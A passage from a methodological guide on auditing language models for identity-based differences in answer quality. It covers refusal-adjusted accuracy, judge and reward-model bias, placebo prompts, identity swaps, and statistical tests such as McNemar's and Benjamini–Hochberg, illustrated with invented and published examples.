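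$$\underbrace{\frac{c}{N}}_{\text{overall accuracy}}=\underbrace{\frac{n}{N}}_{\text{share answered}}\times\underbrace{\frac{c}{n}}_{\text{accuracy among answered}}$$

In this invented example, the model answers equally well for both identities but refuses one of them more often.

| | Identity A | Identity B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 30 | 100 |
| Answered | 970 | 900 |
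| Correct | 776 | 720 |
| Accuracy among answered | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 77.6% | 72.0% |

Refusals rise by 7 percentage points, about as much as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for some users of Claude 3 Opus. The extra refusals alone lower overall accuracy by 5.6 points. The model gives B slightly fewer wrong answers, 180 against 194, though a reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it gives B more.

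When both parts differ, the overall gap splits exactly into a piece due to refusals and a piece due to accuracy. Writing $r$ for the share answered and $q$ for the accuracy among answered,

$$r_Aq_A-r_Bq_B=(r_A-r_B)\,\frac{q_A+q_B}{2}+(q_A-q_B)\,\frac{r_A+r_B}{2}$$

In the example, the first piece is $0.07\times0.80=0.056$ and the second is zero. Overall accuracy is still worth reporting because it is the share of questions for which the user got a correct answer.

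### When the model declines harder questions for one group

Accuracy among answered questions can also mislead. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and the model is 95 percent accurate on the easy ones and 65 percent accurate on the hard ones, whoever is asking. For A, the model refuses 15 of each kind and scores 80.0 percent on the rest. For B, it refuses 100 hard questions. It correctly answers 475 of the 500 easy questions and 260 of the 400 remaining hard ones, which is 735 out of 900, or 81.7 percent. B appears to get better answers, although the model is equally accurate for A and B at each level of difficulty.

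This is *differential missingness*, where answers are missing more often under one identity, which biases the comparison. One remedy is to compare only the questions the model answered under both identities. Here that removes the false advantage, but it also discards many of the hard questions, where a real gap might be largest.

Another remedy is to work out how much the missing answers could matter. The lowest possible accuracy counts every missing answer as wrong, and the highest counts every one as right:

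$$\frac{c}{N}\;\le\;\text{accuracy if the model had answered everything}\;\le\;\frac{c+(N-n)}{N}$$

With the figures from the table, A's accuracy lies between 77.6 and 80.6 percent and B's between 72.0 and 82.0 percent. A's lead over B could be anywhere from −4.4 points, if all of A's missing answers would have been wrong and all of B's right, to +8.6 points, if the reverse were true. Assuming that the missing answers in both groups would all have been right, or all wrong, gives a falsely narrow range of −1.4 to +5.6 points. The wider bounds hold regardless of why the model refused, but they leave out sampling error, so the full uncertainty is larger.

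The width of the range is the sum of the two missing shares, here 3 plus 10 points. Analysis can't narrow it without further assumptions, so it helps to reduce the number of missing answers. Raising the length limit prevents answers from being cut off. For multiple-choice questions on an openly available model, the auditor can also read the probability that the model assigns to each option, even if it would have declined in words. Sorokovikova and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B this way, and the results varied less than those from written answers. However, this method estimates the option the model would have chosen rather than what the user would have received.

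### How a judge reacts to the user's identity

Security reviews and open-ended answers usually need a rater to score them. Because human raters are slow and expensive, auditors often use a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. The security company CrowdStrike used one to assess code from DeepSeek. Some judges write out a verdict, while others, called reward models, give only a number, and developers mostly use them to train chatbots.

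Researchers can test a judge by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the user's identity. Demir and colleagues did this with the Skywork reward model, using answers that contained no race or gender words. The same answer scored higher with "white" in the prompt than with "black" in 69.0 percent of comparisons, and higher with "male" than with "female" in 73.8 percent. The average advantage was about 0.24 points on the reward model's scale in both cases. An audit relying on these scores would have reported worse answers for Black users and women, even though the answers were identical.

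There is a technical reason not to compare such scores across prompts at all. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Adding 10 to every score under one prompt would leave this quantity unchanged. Nothing in the training therefore puts the scores for two different prompts on a common scale.

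The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had three reward models score the same answers to 127 questions, with and without a psychological profile of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by more than one standard deviation. Most of this effect may come from having any profile in the prompt, since a profile of a driven, assertive user moved each model's scores in the same direction as the distressed profile did. These profiles were not demographic, but the disagreement between the models is a reason not to rely on a single judge.

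Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to look for bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers labelled with the supposed writer's gender, ethnicity or education, among other things. Judges favoured answers with an "educated" label but rarely or never mentioned the label in their explanations. The labels described the writer of the answer, not the user, so the experiment doesn't measure the bias that would affect an audit of users.

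### Hiding the identity from the judge

One precaution is to give the judge the no-identity version of the task along with the answer. Some studies hide less. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), the judge did not know which instructions the model had received but still saw the user's profile. That is reasonable for testing whether an answer suits the user, but would not be enough for comparing quality between identities.

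Answers can also reveal the user's identity, for instance by opening with "As a nurse, you will know". *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested whether putting "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of identical answers changed their scores. Demir and colleagues report that such statements shift reward models' preferences. An auditor should therefore remove references to the user's identity before scoring the answers, using the same rules for every identity.

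Demir and colleagues used fixed rules to swap race and gender words, but left quotations, computer code and phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. They chose rules over a language model partly because a model might introduce other changes. Their rules cannot catch names or indirect hints. Removing text from answers can also remove part of the problem being measured, such as a patronising aside, so the auditor should keep the original answers and assess their tone separately.

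Dialect is harder to remove. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models disfavour answers in African American Language, even when the user also wrote in it. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found smaller preferences that changed direction with the subject. Rewriting every answer in standard English would hide the dialect but could also correct or introduce mistakes.

Hiding explicit labels may not be enough either. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether school essays came from native English speakers. When it made a guess, it was right 75 to 87 percent of the time, and its scoring was more biased for the essays where it guessed correctly. Essays probably reveal more about their writers than a chatbot's answers reveal about the user, but those answers could still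 reveal the user's identity to a grader.

An auditor can check whether answers leak the user's identity by training a simple classifier to guess it from the answers alone. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) used this method to look for differences in treatment. With six racial and ethnic groups, random guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time, and the only statistically significant accuracy was 18.6 percent. Accuracy near chance suggests that little of the identity remains in the answers, but higher accuracy is ambiguous because the classifier may have picked up a real difference in quality.

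Hiding the user's identity from a model judge does not make it neutral on matters of taste. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of human raters. With no identity in the prompt, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Telling a chat-trained model to answer as a Black rater moved its ratings further from those of Black raters on average. This matters for scoring tone, but much less for checking whether a dose is correct.

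If the judge compares two answers side by side, it should compare them in both orders. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested models that chose between applicants in hiring, lending and medical triage. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect they measured.

### When the judge's mistakes create a gap

A judge that never sees the identity can still make different mistakes for different groups, for example because one group's answers are longer or more technical. Two rates describe its mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed answers that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true flaw rate is $\theta$, the observed rate is

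$$p=\underbrace{\text{sensitivity}\times\theta}_{\text{real flaws flagged}}+\underbrace{(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)}_{\text{false alarms}}$$

Suppose that 20 percent of answers are flawed under both identities, and that the judge raises more false alarms for B.

| | Identity A | Identity B |
|---|---|---|
| True flaw rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
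| Real flaws flagged, per 1,000 answers | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 answers | 40 | 96 |
| Observed flaw rate | 22.0% | 27.6% |

The judge produced the whole 5.6-point gap. False alarms matter even more when flaws are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If the true flaw rate were 2 percent, the same judge would give observed rates of 6.7 and 13.6 percent.

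Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judges:

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With each group's own error rates, this correction returns 20 percent for both. With a single averaged specificity of 0.915, it returns 16.6 percent for A and 23.4 percent for B. The false gap grows to 6.9 points, so a correction that ignores group differences can be worse than no correction. The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, so it cannot make up for a poor judge.

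To estimate the judge's error rates for each identity group, people must label answers given to that group without knowing the user's stated identity, which the judge should not know either. They should label a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of roughly 0.2 that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, and no formula could produce a useful estimate from zero flags.

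The auditor also needs many labels. With 100 sound answers per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for a 7-point difference in specificity runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the auditor could easily miss the difference that produced the false gap above. With 400 per group, it runs from about 3 to 11. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, estimated its judge's specificity from 94 examples. It then assumed that the judge's error rates also held for a kind of comparison missing from those examples, and called this assumption plausible but untested. In an identity audit, assuming equal error rates across groups could hide the differences in error rates that the labels are meant to detect.

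## Building prompt pairs and control conditions

After choosing the cues, tasks and scoring method, the auditor can write the prompts. The table shows the parts of four prompts based on the coat question.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Memory line for identity A | "MEMORY: User left school at 22" |
| Memory line for identity B | "MEMORY: User left school at 14" |
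| Memory line for the placebo text | "MEMORY: User has a green kettle" |
| Memory line for the no-identity baseline | None |
| Task | "A shop cuts the price of a $200 coat by 20 percent, then raises the new price by 20 percent. What does the coat cost?" |
| Answer format | "End with the price in dollars." |

Each prompt consists of the system prompt, one version of the memory line, the task and the answer format, in that order. The prompts for A and B form the prompt pair and differ in one number, so their length, grammar and layout match. The *placebo text* has the same form and length as the identity lines but contains no information about the user's schooling.

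The task should not reveal or contradict the stated identity. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to people in distress by putting one sentence of the form "I'm [identity]" in front of real social media posts. They first discarded every post that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

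A short program can confirm that the prompts in a pair differ only where intended. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) describes such a check in an experiment where models played people seeking help, with and without a personality profile. The biographical details were byte-for-byte identical in both versions, but removing the profile shortened the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723, so any difference in behaviour could have come from the profile's content or its length.

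Settings outside the prompt matter too, particularly the limit on response length. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without personas, allowing 300 tokens per response. In 11,826 of 19,536 cases, the open model GPT-OSS 20B used all its tokens on internal reasoning and returned nothing. Its accuracy was 8.5 points lower with personas, but nobody can tell how much of that drop came from empty responses. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, had the same problem until the researchers reran its empty items with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Personas then changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

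### The quantity and the three comparisons

The quality gap for a whole set of tasks is the average of the gaps on the individual tasks:

$$\bar\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\bar s_A(t)-\bar s_B(t)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\bar s_A(t)$ is the average score on task $t$ over repeated runs under identity A. If the model prices the coat correctly in nine of ten runs for A and seven of ten for B, that task contributes 0.2. The scores are subtracted within each task, so a hard task lowers both scores without distorting the gap.

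The same formula works for any two of the four prompts. Suppose accuracy is 80 percent with no stated identity, 77 percent with the placebo text, 77 percent with identity A and 74 percent with identity B.

| Comparison | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity against no-identity baseline | Does adding this line change accuracy at all? | −3 | −6 |
| Identity against placebo text | Does what the line says about the user matter? | 0 | −3 |
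| Identity against identity | Do the two users get equally good answers? | +3 against B | −3 against A |

An auditor who tested only A against the baseline would find a three-point loss and might report discrimination against people who left school at 22. In fact the model treats them no worse than someone with a green kettle. Testing only B would give the right direction but double the size of the loss that the content explains. Writing $P$ for the placebo and $0$ for the baseline,

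$$\bar\Delta(B,0)=\bar\Delta(B,P)+\bar\Delta(P,0)$$

and the last term, the effect of adding any such text, has nothing to do with B. In a direct comparison of A with B it cancels, provided that the two lines are alike enough for it to be the same size in both. Only that comparison measures unequal treatment. The baseline is still useful afterwards for telling which group's answers changed.

Goel and colleagues made all three comparisons, using identities that described the user. Their 16 conditions included nine marginalised identities, four majority ones, "I'm a student", "I'm a teacher" and no disclosure. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most two percentage points in all but one case. But when the identity was marginalised, some models more often blamed it for the writer's distress without any support in the post. In one example, the reply mentioned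 "financial worries" when the writer was White but "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. In one collection of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash did this in 8.7 percent of responses to marginalised identities and 0.3 percent of responses to majority identities. The rate for students and teachers never exceeded 1.4 percent, so self-disclosure alone doesn't explain the result.

The matching was incomplete, though. "Straight" is a counterpart for "gay", and "White" for "Black", but nobody in the experiment said "I'm a citizen" or "I'm not disabled". Immigrants had the highest rate, up to 34 percent, but no direct counterpart for comparison.

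### How much irrelevant text can move a score

The effect of adding text would hardly matter if it were always tiny. The largest measured effects come from text that describes the model. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave nine open models lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", followed by questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They used twelve names and six colours, and scored each task by the persona that did worst:

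$$\text{robustness}=\min_{p}\big[\text{accuracy}(p)-\text{accuracy}(0)\big]$$

This score differed significantly from zero in 14 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the line gave a name or a colour. The largest drops approached 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the typical effect, but a regression over all the personas also showed a significant average loss. Larger models were no more robust. In 3 to 14 percent of tasks the score was positive, meaning every irrelevant persona beat the bare question, so added text can raise performance above the no-identity baseline as well as lower it.

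Irrelevant descriptions of the user seem to have smaller effects. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an irrelevant user profile lowered accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and a test of common sense by up to 4.3 percent, but Zheng and colleagues found that a sentence describing the audience raised accuracy slightly. Both studies compare prompts that include a description with prompts that don't, so neither shows that one kind of user gets better answers than another.

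Even text with no personal content can change a model's behaviour. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played investors with different instructions about risk. Repeating a legal notice at every step, such as "This simulation is provided for research and evaluation purposes only", shifted its behaviour slightly but detectably. If the notice had no effect, chance would produce a shift at least this large about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.041).

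A placebo can also show that a description of the user does matter. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added stored facts about users, such as their age, occupation or disability, to open-ended questions and sorted each step of a model's written reasoning by the value it appealed to. They compared the resulting changes with those produced by a placebo, which was content-free text. In all four models, the facts about users changed the reasoning considerably more. This is evidence that the content of the stored facts affects reasoning, but it doesn't establish a quality gap because the questions had no right answers.

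### Choosing a placebo

A good placebo has the same format as the identity line. In an experiment where models played survey respondents with particular predispositions, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used hobbies and daily routines as the placebo, written in the same format as the real attributes. The real attributes reproduced the links between people's answers better than the placebo in 99 percent of comparisons on paired halves of the data, so prompt length could not explain the improvement.

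It is harder to find a placebo, meaning text that reveals nothing about the trait. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used names, which are irrelevant to mathematics but suggest gender and origin, so a favourite colour is a better placebo for an audit of either. "I'm a teacher" may be harmless in a study of race but is useless in one of education. As a precaution, an auditor can write five or ten placebos and report the range of their effects. If an identity changes accuracy by two points and the placebos change it by between minus three and plus three, the auditor has little reason to think that the trait matters.

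A comparison between two identities still needs a control, because changing even one word in a prompt can change some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should not affect the diagnosis. They did not vary the user's identity. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time after the gender swap and 14.1 percent of the time when the researchers instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, a small but significant difference.

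They matched each rewording to the swap by the share of tokens it altered. This matters because, on one question about whether patients could manage at home, altering 5 percent of the tokens changed 6 percent of a model's answers, while altering 60 percent changed 14 percent. They also tested making patients' messages more expressive, with exclamations and words like "really". On the same question, this changed answers from the smaller of two Llama models 26 percentage points more often than adding one fixed sentence did, but only 17 points more often than a rewording of matched size. For the larger model, the difference was 10 points compared with the fixed sentence and 2 points compared with the matched rewording.

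Rerunning the identical prompt to find the noise floor is not a sufficient control either. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output more than rerunning the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14, it did not change the output significantly more than a rewording did.

All these figures count changed answers regardless of direction, so they are a limited measure of a quality gap. Suppose swapping an identity changes 14 percent of answers. If half go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, there is no gap, but if all go from right to wrong, the gap is 14 points. A harmless rewording could change just as many answers in either case. Yang and colleagues showed why direction matters using 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the model's guess about their profession only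 0.7 points more often than rewording did, but swapping to female consistently shifted the log-odds towards "nurse" by about half a unit. An audit of quality should therefore compare the signed gap, $\bar\Delta(A,B)$, with the signed gaps that rewordings produce.

### Several wordings and several traits

Any sentence that states a trait also carries other information. "User left school at 14" contains a particular verb, a number and a mention of school, and the model may react to any of them. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a "compound treatment", a term from the study of cause and effect. The auditor should therefore write several versions of the cue, such as "User finished school aged 14" and "School ended at 14 for this user", and use each one with every identity. Each wording then appears equally often for A and B, so its general effect on accuracy cancels. A gap probably comes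 from the trait if it has the same sign under most wordings, and from the particular sentence if it appears under only one.

Traits can also interact. A *factorial design* tests them in combination, as in this invented example with two levels of schooling and two countries.

| Accuracy | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left school at 22 | 80% | 79% |
| Left school at 14 | 78% | 70% |

Someone who changed one trait at a time, starting from the top left, would find a two-point loss for schooling and a one-point loss for country. Adding them predicts 77 percent for a user with both traits, but that user gets 70. The extra loss is the interaction:

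$$(79-70)-(80-78)=7\text{ points}$$

Crossing traits is also efficient, because every answer contributes to the estimates for both schooling and country. But the number of prompts grows quickly. Four traits with three levels each make 81 combinations. With five wordings, 500 tasks and ten runs of each prompt, the audit would need just over two million answers. An auditor can test a balanced selection of the combinations instead, but then can't estimate some of the more complicated interactions.

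### Swapping identities between roles

Some requests involve a second person, such as a rival for a job. The auditor can give the user and the other person different identities, then swap them in a second version of the prompt. Both versions name the same two groups, so a model that becomes cautious whenever a prompt mentions China, for example, should be equally cautious in both.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful example of such a swap. It measured refusals, but the design would work equally well for correctness. The October study tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In its 576 main requests, the user wants help gaining power at nobody's expense, reducing somebody else's power, or taking power from somebody. In one, a new PhD wants to become the only official who sets the terms of a national research archive, which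 its contributors currently decide. Another 192 control requests shift nobody's power but might still make a model refuse, such as asking how a type of scam works.

The requests vary by kind of power, setting, size of the affected party and the user's existing standing. Martorell and colleagues used a third of the possible combinations, chosen so that every kind of power appears equally often in every setting. The system prompt gives the user's country, and the request gives the affected party's nationality. Nine pairs of countries, each run in both directions, make 18 conditions. The judge received the request and the response but not the system prompt, so the user's country was hidden from it.

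To summarise a swap, the researchers counted the requests that a model refused in only one direction. If $b$ is the number refused only in the first direction and $c$ the number refused only in the second, the index is

$$d=\frac{b-c}{b+c}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the changes balance. In an audit of quality, $b$ and $c$ would count discordant pairs, where the model answers correctly under only one identity. Random variation between runs also produces changes, but without bias these should go in each direction equally often. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, relies on the same assumption.

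Models may lean in different directions, so Martorell and colleagues also took the absolute value of $d$ for each model. This value is rarely zero, even without bias. With four changes, for example, a three-to-one split is common by chance and gives 0.5. They therefore subtracted the average absolute value that coin flips would produce.

Their main comparison pooled the United States against China with American allies against Chinese allies. On the main requests, the index exceeded chance by 0.14. Yet average refusal rates in the two directions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. Both can be true because the index ignores requests whose outcome did not change. With $N$ requests,

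$$\underbrace{\frac{b-c}{N}}_{\text{gap in refusal rates}}=\underbrace{\frac{b-c}{b+c}}_{\text{index}}\times\underbrace{\frac{b+c}{N}}_{\text{share that changed}}$$

Each model received 1,152 pairs of main requests in this comparison, and its decision changed in 134 of them on average. A model with exactly 134 changes, 81 in one direction and 53 in the other, would have an index of 28/134, or 0.21. If the direction of each change were random, the index would be about 0.07, so the excess is 0.14. But the model's refusal rates would differ by only 28/1,152, or 2.4 percentage points. If another model had the same imbalance in the opposite direction, the average gap across the two would be zero, while their average excess would still be 0.14. Some of this cancellation probably happened, because when the United States and China themselves changed places, individual models showed more bias than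 chance on requests to reduce or take power, but the models had no significant direction in common.

Two checks support the index. On the control requests, it did not detectably exceed chance. The researchers also swapped pairs of neutral countries, such as Chile and Jordan, choosing different countries for different requests. Because the labels "first" and "second" are arbitrary for these pairs, any preferences should cancel out. The index's excess over chance was −0.004, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. This confirms that the correction for chance works, but it doesn't show that models treat all neutral countries alike.

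PowerBench also shows the risk of relying on a no-identity baseline. Refusal rates were 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points higher when the prompt included nationalities than when it didn't, a much larger difference than the gap between the two directions. Someone who compared only American users with the baseline could have concluded that models discriminate against Americans. PowerBench had no placebo condition, so part of the increase may come from the extra text in the system prompt.

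Swapping can also miss bias because it changes both people's identities at once. Martorell and colleagues used all 18 conditions to estimate the effects of the user's country and the affected party's country separately. On the control requests, the odds of refusal were 1.37 times as high for users from China as for users from the United States, and also 1.37 times as high when the affected party was Chinese instead of American. Each direction of the swap contained one Chinese and one American party, so the two effects cancelled and the swap showed no bias. To test whether the user's identity matters, an auditor therefore also needs pairs in which only that identity changes.

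## Telling a real gap from chance

Two sets of scored answers will nearly always differ a little, even if the user's identity has no effect, so the auditor has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to work through because it reports detailed results for many stated identities tested on the same tasks. A different team, whose first author is also named Gupta, ran the 2023 role-playing study.

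### Eighteen developers and one neutral prompt

The researchers described the user as Brazilian, Indian or Spanish, as a man, a woman or non-binary, and as a junior developer with one year of experience or a senior one with seven. They call the 18 combinations "personas", though each describes the user rather than the model. A prompt with no description served as the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B each attempted 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, once under each of the 19 prompts. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

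The researchers tried five ways of presenting the description and kept the one that made the model refer to the user's identity most, so a subtler wording might have smaller effects. They included no placebo text.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Correct, range over personas | 64.0–67.4% | 40.1–42.4% |
| Maintainability, neutral prompt | 75.6 | 75.6 |
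| Maintainability, range over personas | 65.8–73.5 | 75.8–76.9 |
| Style, neutral prompt | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Style, range over personas | 4.3–5.0 | 6.5–6.7 |
| Security warnings per 100 programs | 0.2 | 5.7 |

The maintainability index combines a program's length and complexity into one score, and code with a higher score should be easier to change later. Gemini's code scored significantly lower for all 18 personas than for the neutral prompt. The researchers measured the size of these differences with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random program written for the persona scores higher than a random neutral one, minus the chance that it scores lower. The delta reached −0.52 for Spanish junior women. The paper's abstract describes all these effects as negligible, with deltas below 0.15 in magnitude, but 15 of the 18 deltas in its results are larger than that.

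Chance does not plausibly explain the differences in maintainability, because each average has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. The differences also appear when the neutral prompt is left out, since the lowest average for any senior persona (71.4) is above the highest for any junior one (70.1). But Gupta and colleagues warn that text in the user's own language can lengthen a program and so lower the index without making the code worse. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences.

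Gemini's style scores were higher for seven personas, and the differences were statistically significant but negligible. The security results are close to uninformative because Gemini's roughly 20,000 programs produced only 40 warnings, all of low severity, and contest problems offer few chances to mishandle a password or a database.

Both models often mentioned the user's identity, and did so more often in their reasoning than in their final responses. GPT-OSS mentioned nationality in 70.1 percent of its reasoning traces and 16.7 percent of its final responses, and gender in 31.1 percent and 0.9 percent. Gemini mentioned nationality in 30.2 percent of its reasoning traces and 8.6 percent of its final responses. Greetings such as "Olá" or "Namaste" were more common in Gemini's final responses (65.4 percent) than in its reasoning traces (19.2 percent). These identity markers are a poor guide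 to correctness. Gemini's final responses contained the fewest markers for Indian users and for non-binary users, yet its correctness dropped most for the Indian non-binary junior developer.

### McNemar's test on the largest drop

Gemini solved 675 problems for that developer and 713 under the neutral prompt, a gap of −3.6 percentage points. The problems fall into four groups: those Gemini solved under both prompts, only for the developer, only under the neutral prompt, and under neither.

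| | Persona correct | Persona wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral correct** | 635 | 78 |
| **Neutral wrong** | 40 | 302 |

On 937 problems the two prompts had the same result, so those problems cannot favour either prompt. The other 118 are discordant pairs. If the description made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 59 would favour the neutral prompt. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is. With $b$ pairs in one direction and $c$ in the other,

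$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{78-40}{\sqrt{118}}=3.50$$

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 5 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0005). Gupta and colleagues report p = 0.00066 because they first subtracted 1 from the difference, which is called a continuity correction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this. They calculated the corrected test's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. The rate averaged only 1.9 percent when it was nominally 5 percent, so the corrected test also misses real differences too often. They recommend the uncorrected test or a variant called the mid-p test, though the choice matters little with 118 discordant pairs.

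The study also reports an odds ratio of 0.51, which is 40 divided by 78 and describes only the discordant pairs. Gemini's chance of solving a problem fell from 67.6 to 64.0 percent with the persona, so the ratio does not mean that the persona halved that chance.

Pairing is what makes the gap detectable. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.676\times0.324+0.640\times0.360}{1055}}\approx 2.1\text{ points}$$

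Subtracting within each problem removes the differences in difficulty that both prompts share:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}=\frac{\sqrt{118-1.4}}{1055}\approx 1.0\text{ point}$$

Pairing narrows the 95 percent confidence interval from [−7.6, +0.4] points to [−5.6, −1.6]. An unpaired study would have needed about four times as many problems for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra data.

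### Eighteen comparisons

Among the 18 Gemini comparisons, the Indian non-binary junior developer had the largest drop, but the largest of many differences is likely to look impressive even when none is real. With 18 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{18}$, or 60 percent. Eight of the 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/18=0.0028$. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 percent but makes real gaps harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared real. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05\times k/18$. The largest p-value at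 or below its threshold counts as a discovery, along with every smaller one.

| Rank | Persona | Gap | p-value | Threshold at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indian non-binary junior | −3.60 | 0.0007 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | Brazilian non-binary junior | −2.56 | 0.0112 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | Brazilian male junior | −2.56 | 0.0172 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | Brazilian female junior | −2.56 | 0.0191 | 0.0111 |
| 8 | Spanish male junior | −1.99 | 0.0466 | 0.0222 |

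Only the first passes, and neither method yields more than one discovery. Dropping the continuity correction lowers the p-values slightly but leaves both counts, eight and one, unchanged.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) discuss this question for medical trials in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*. If a trial tests several doses of a drug and the company will claim success when any one of them works, the analysis should correct for the number of doses. If the trial tests unrelated drugs and draws a separate conclusion about each, they argue that no correction is needed. An audit that would call a model biased on finding any gap among 18 identities is like the trial of several doses, so it should correct too. An auditor who chose one identity in advance and tested only that one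 doesn't need to correct.

### One neutral run behind every comparison

All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt, but every comparison uses the same neutral run. If that run scored unusually high by chance, all 18 personas would look worse at once. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a real gap than 18 independent comparisons would be, which would all fall below neutral by chance only once in 262,144 attempts, like 18 coin tosses all landing on a side named in advance.

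If the descriptions had no effect, the 19 prompts would amount to 19 runs of a single prompt, and each would be equally likely to get the highest score. The neutral prompt would therefore come first one time in 19, or about 5 percent of the time. It would come last equally often, and an auditor would probably have found that just as striking. Eighteen deficits out of 18 are therefore roughly as surprising as a single test result with p = 0.1.

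The size of the deficit is also weak evidence that describing the user lowered Gemini's accuracy, and the description's content need not be the cause. The 18 gaps average −1.67 points, a slightly larger deficit than the paper's stated −1.54. The personas' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the neutral score came from the same distribution, it would land at least this far from their average about 8 or 9 percent of the time.

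Molloy and colleagues explain that sharing one control group makes at least one false alarm somewhat less likely than using 18 separate control groups would, but when one occurs, others are more likely to occur too. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several groups with one control, allows for this dependence. The auditor can also reduce this dependence by running the neutral prompt more often than the others. For a fixed total number of runs, the comparisons are most precise when the neutral prompt gets about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each of the $k$ identities, which here means about four times as many.

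### Comparing the personas with each other

Comparisons between personas test directly for unequal treatment, and they do not use the neutral run. These figures are the published Gemini scores averaged by trait.

| Trait | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Junior / senior | 65.4% / 66.5% |
| Brazilian / Indian / Spanish | 65.6% / 65.8% / 66.3% |
| Man / woman / non-binary | 66.1% / 66.0% / 65.7% |

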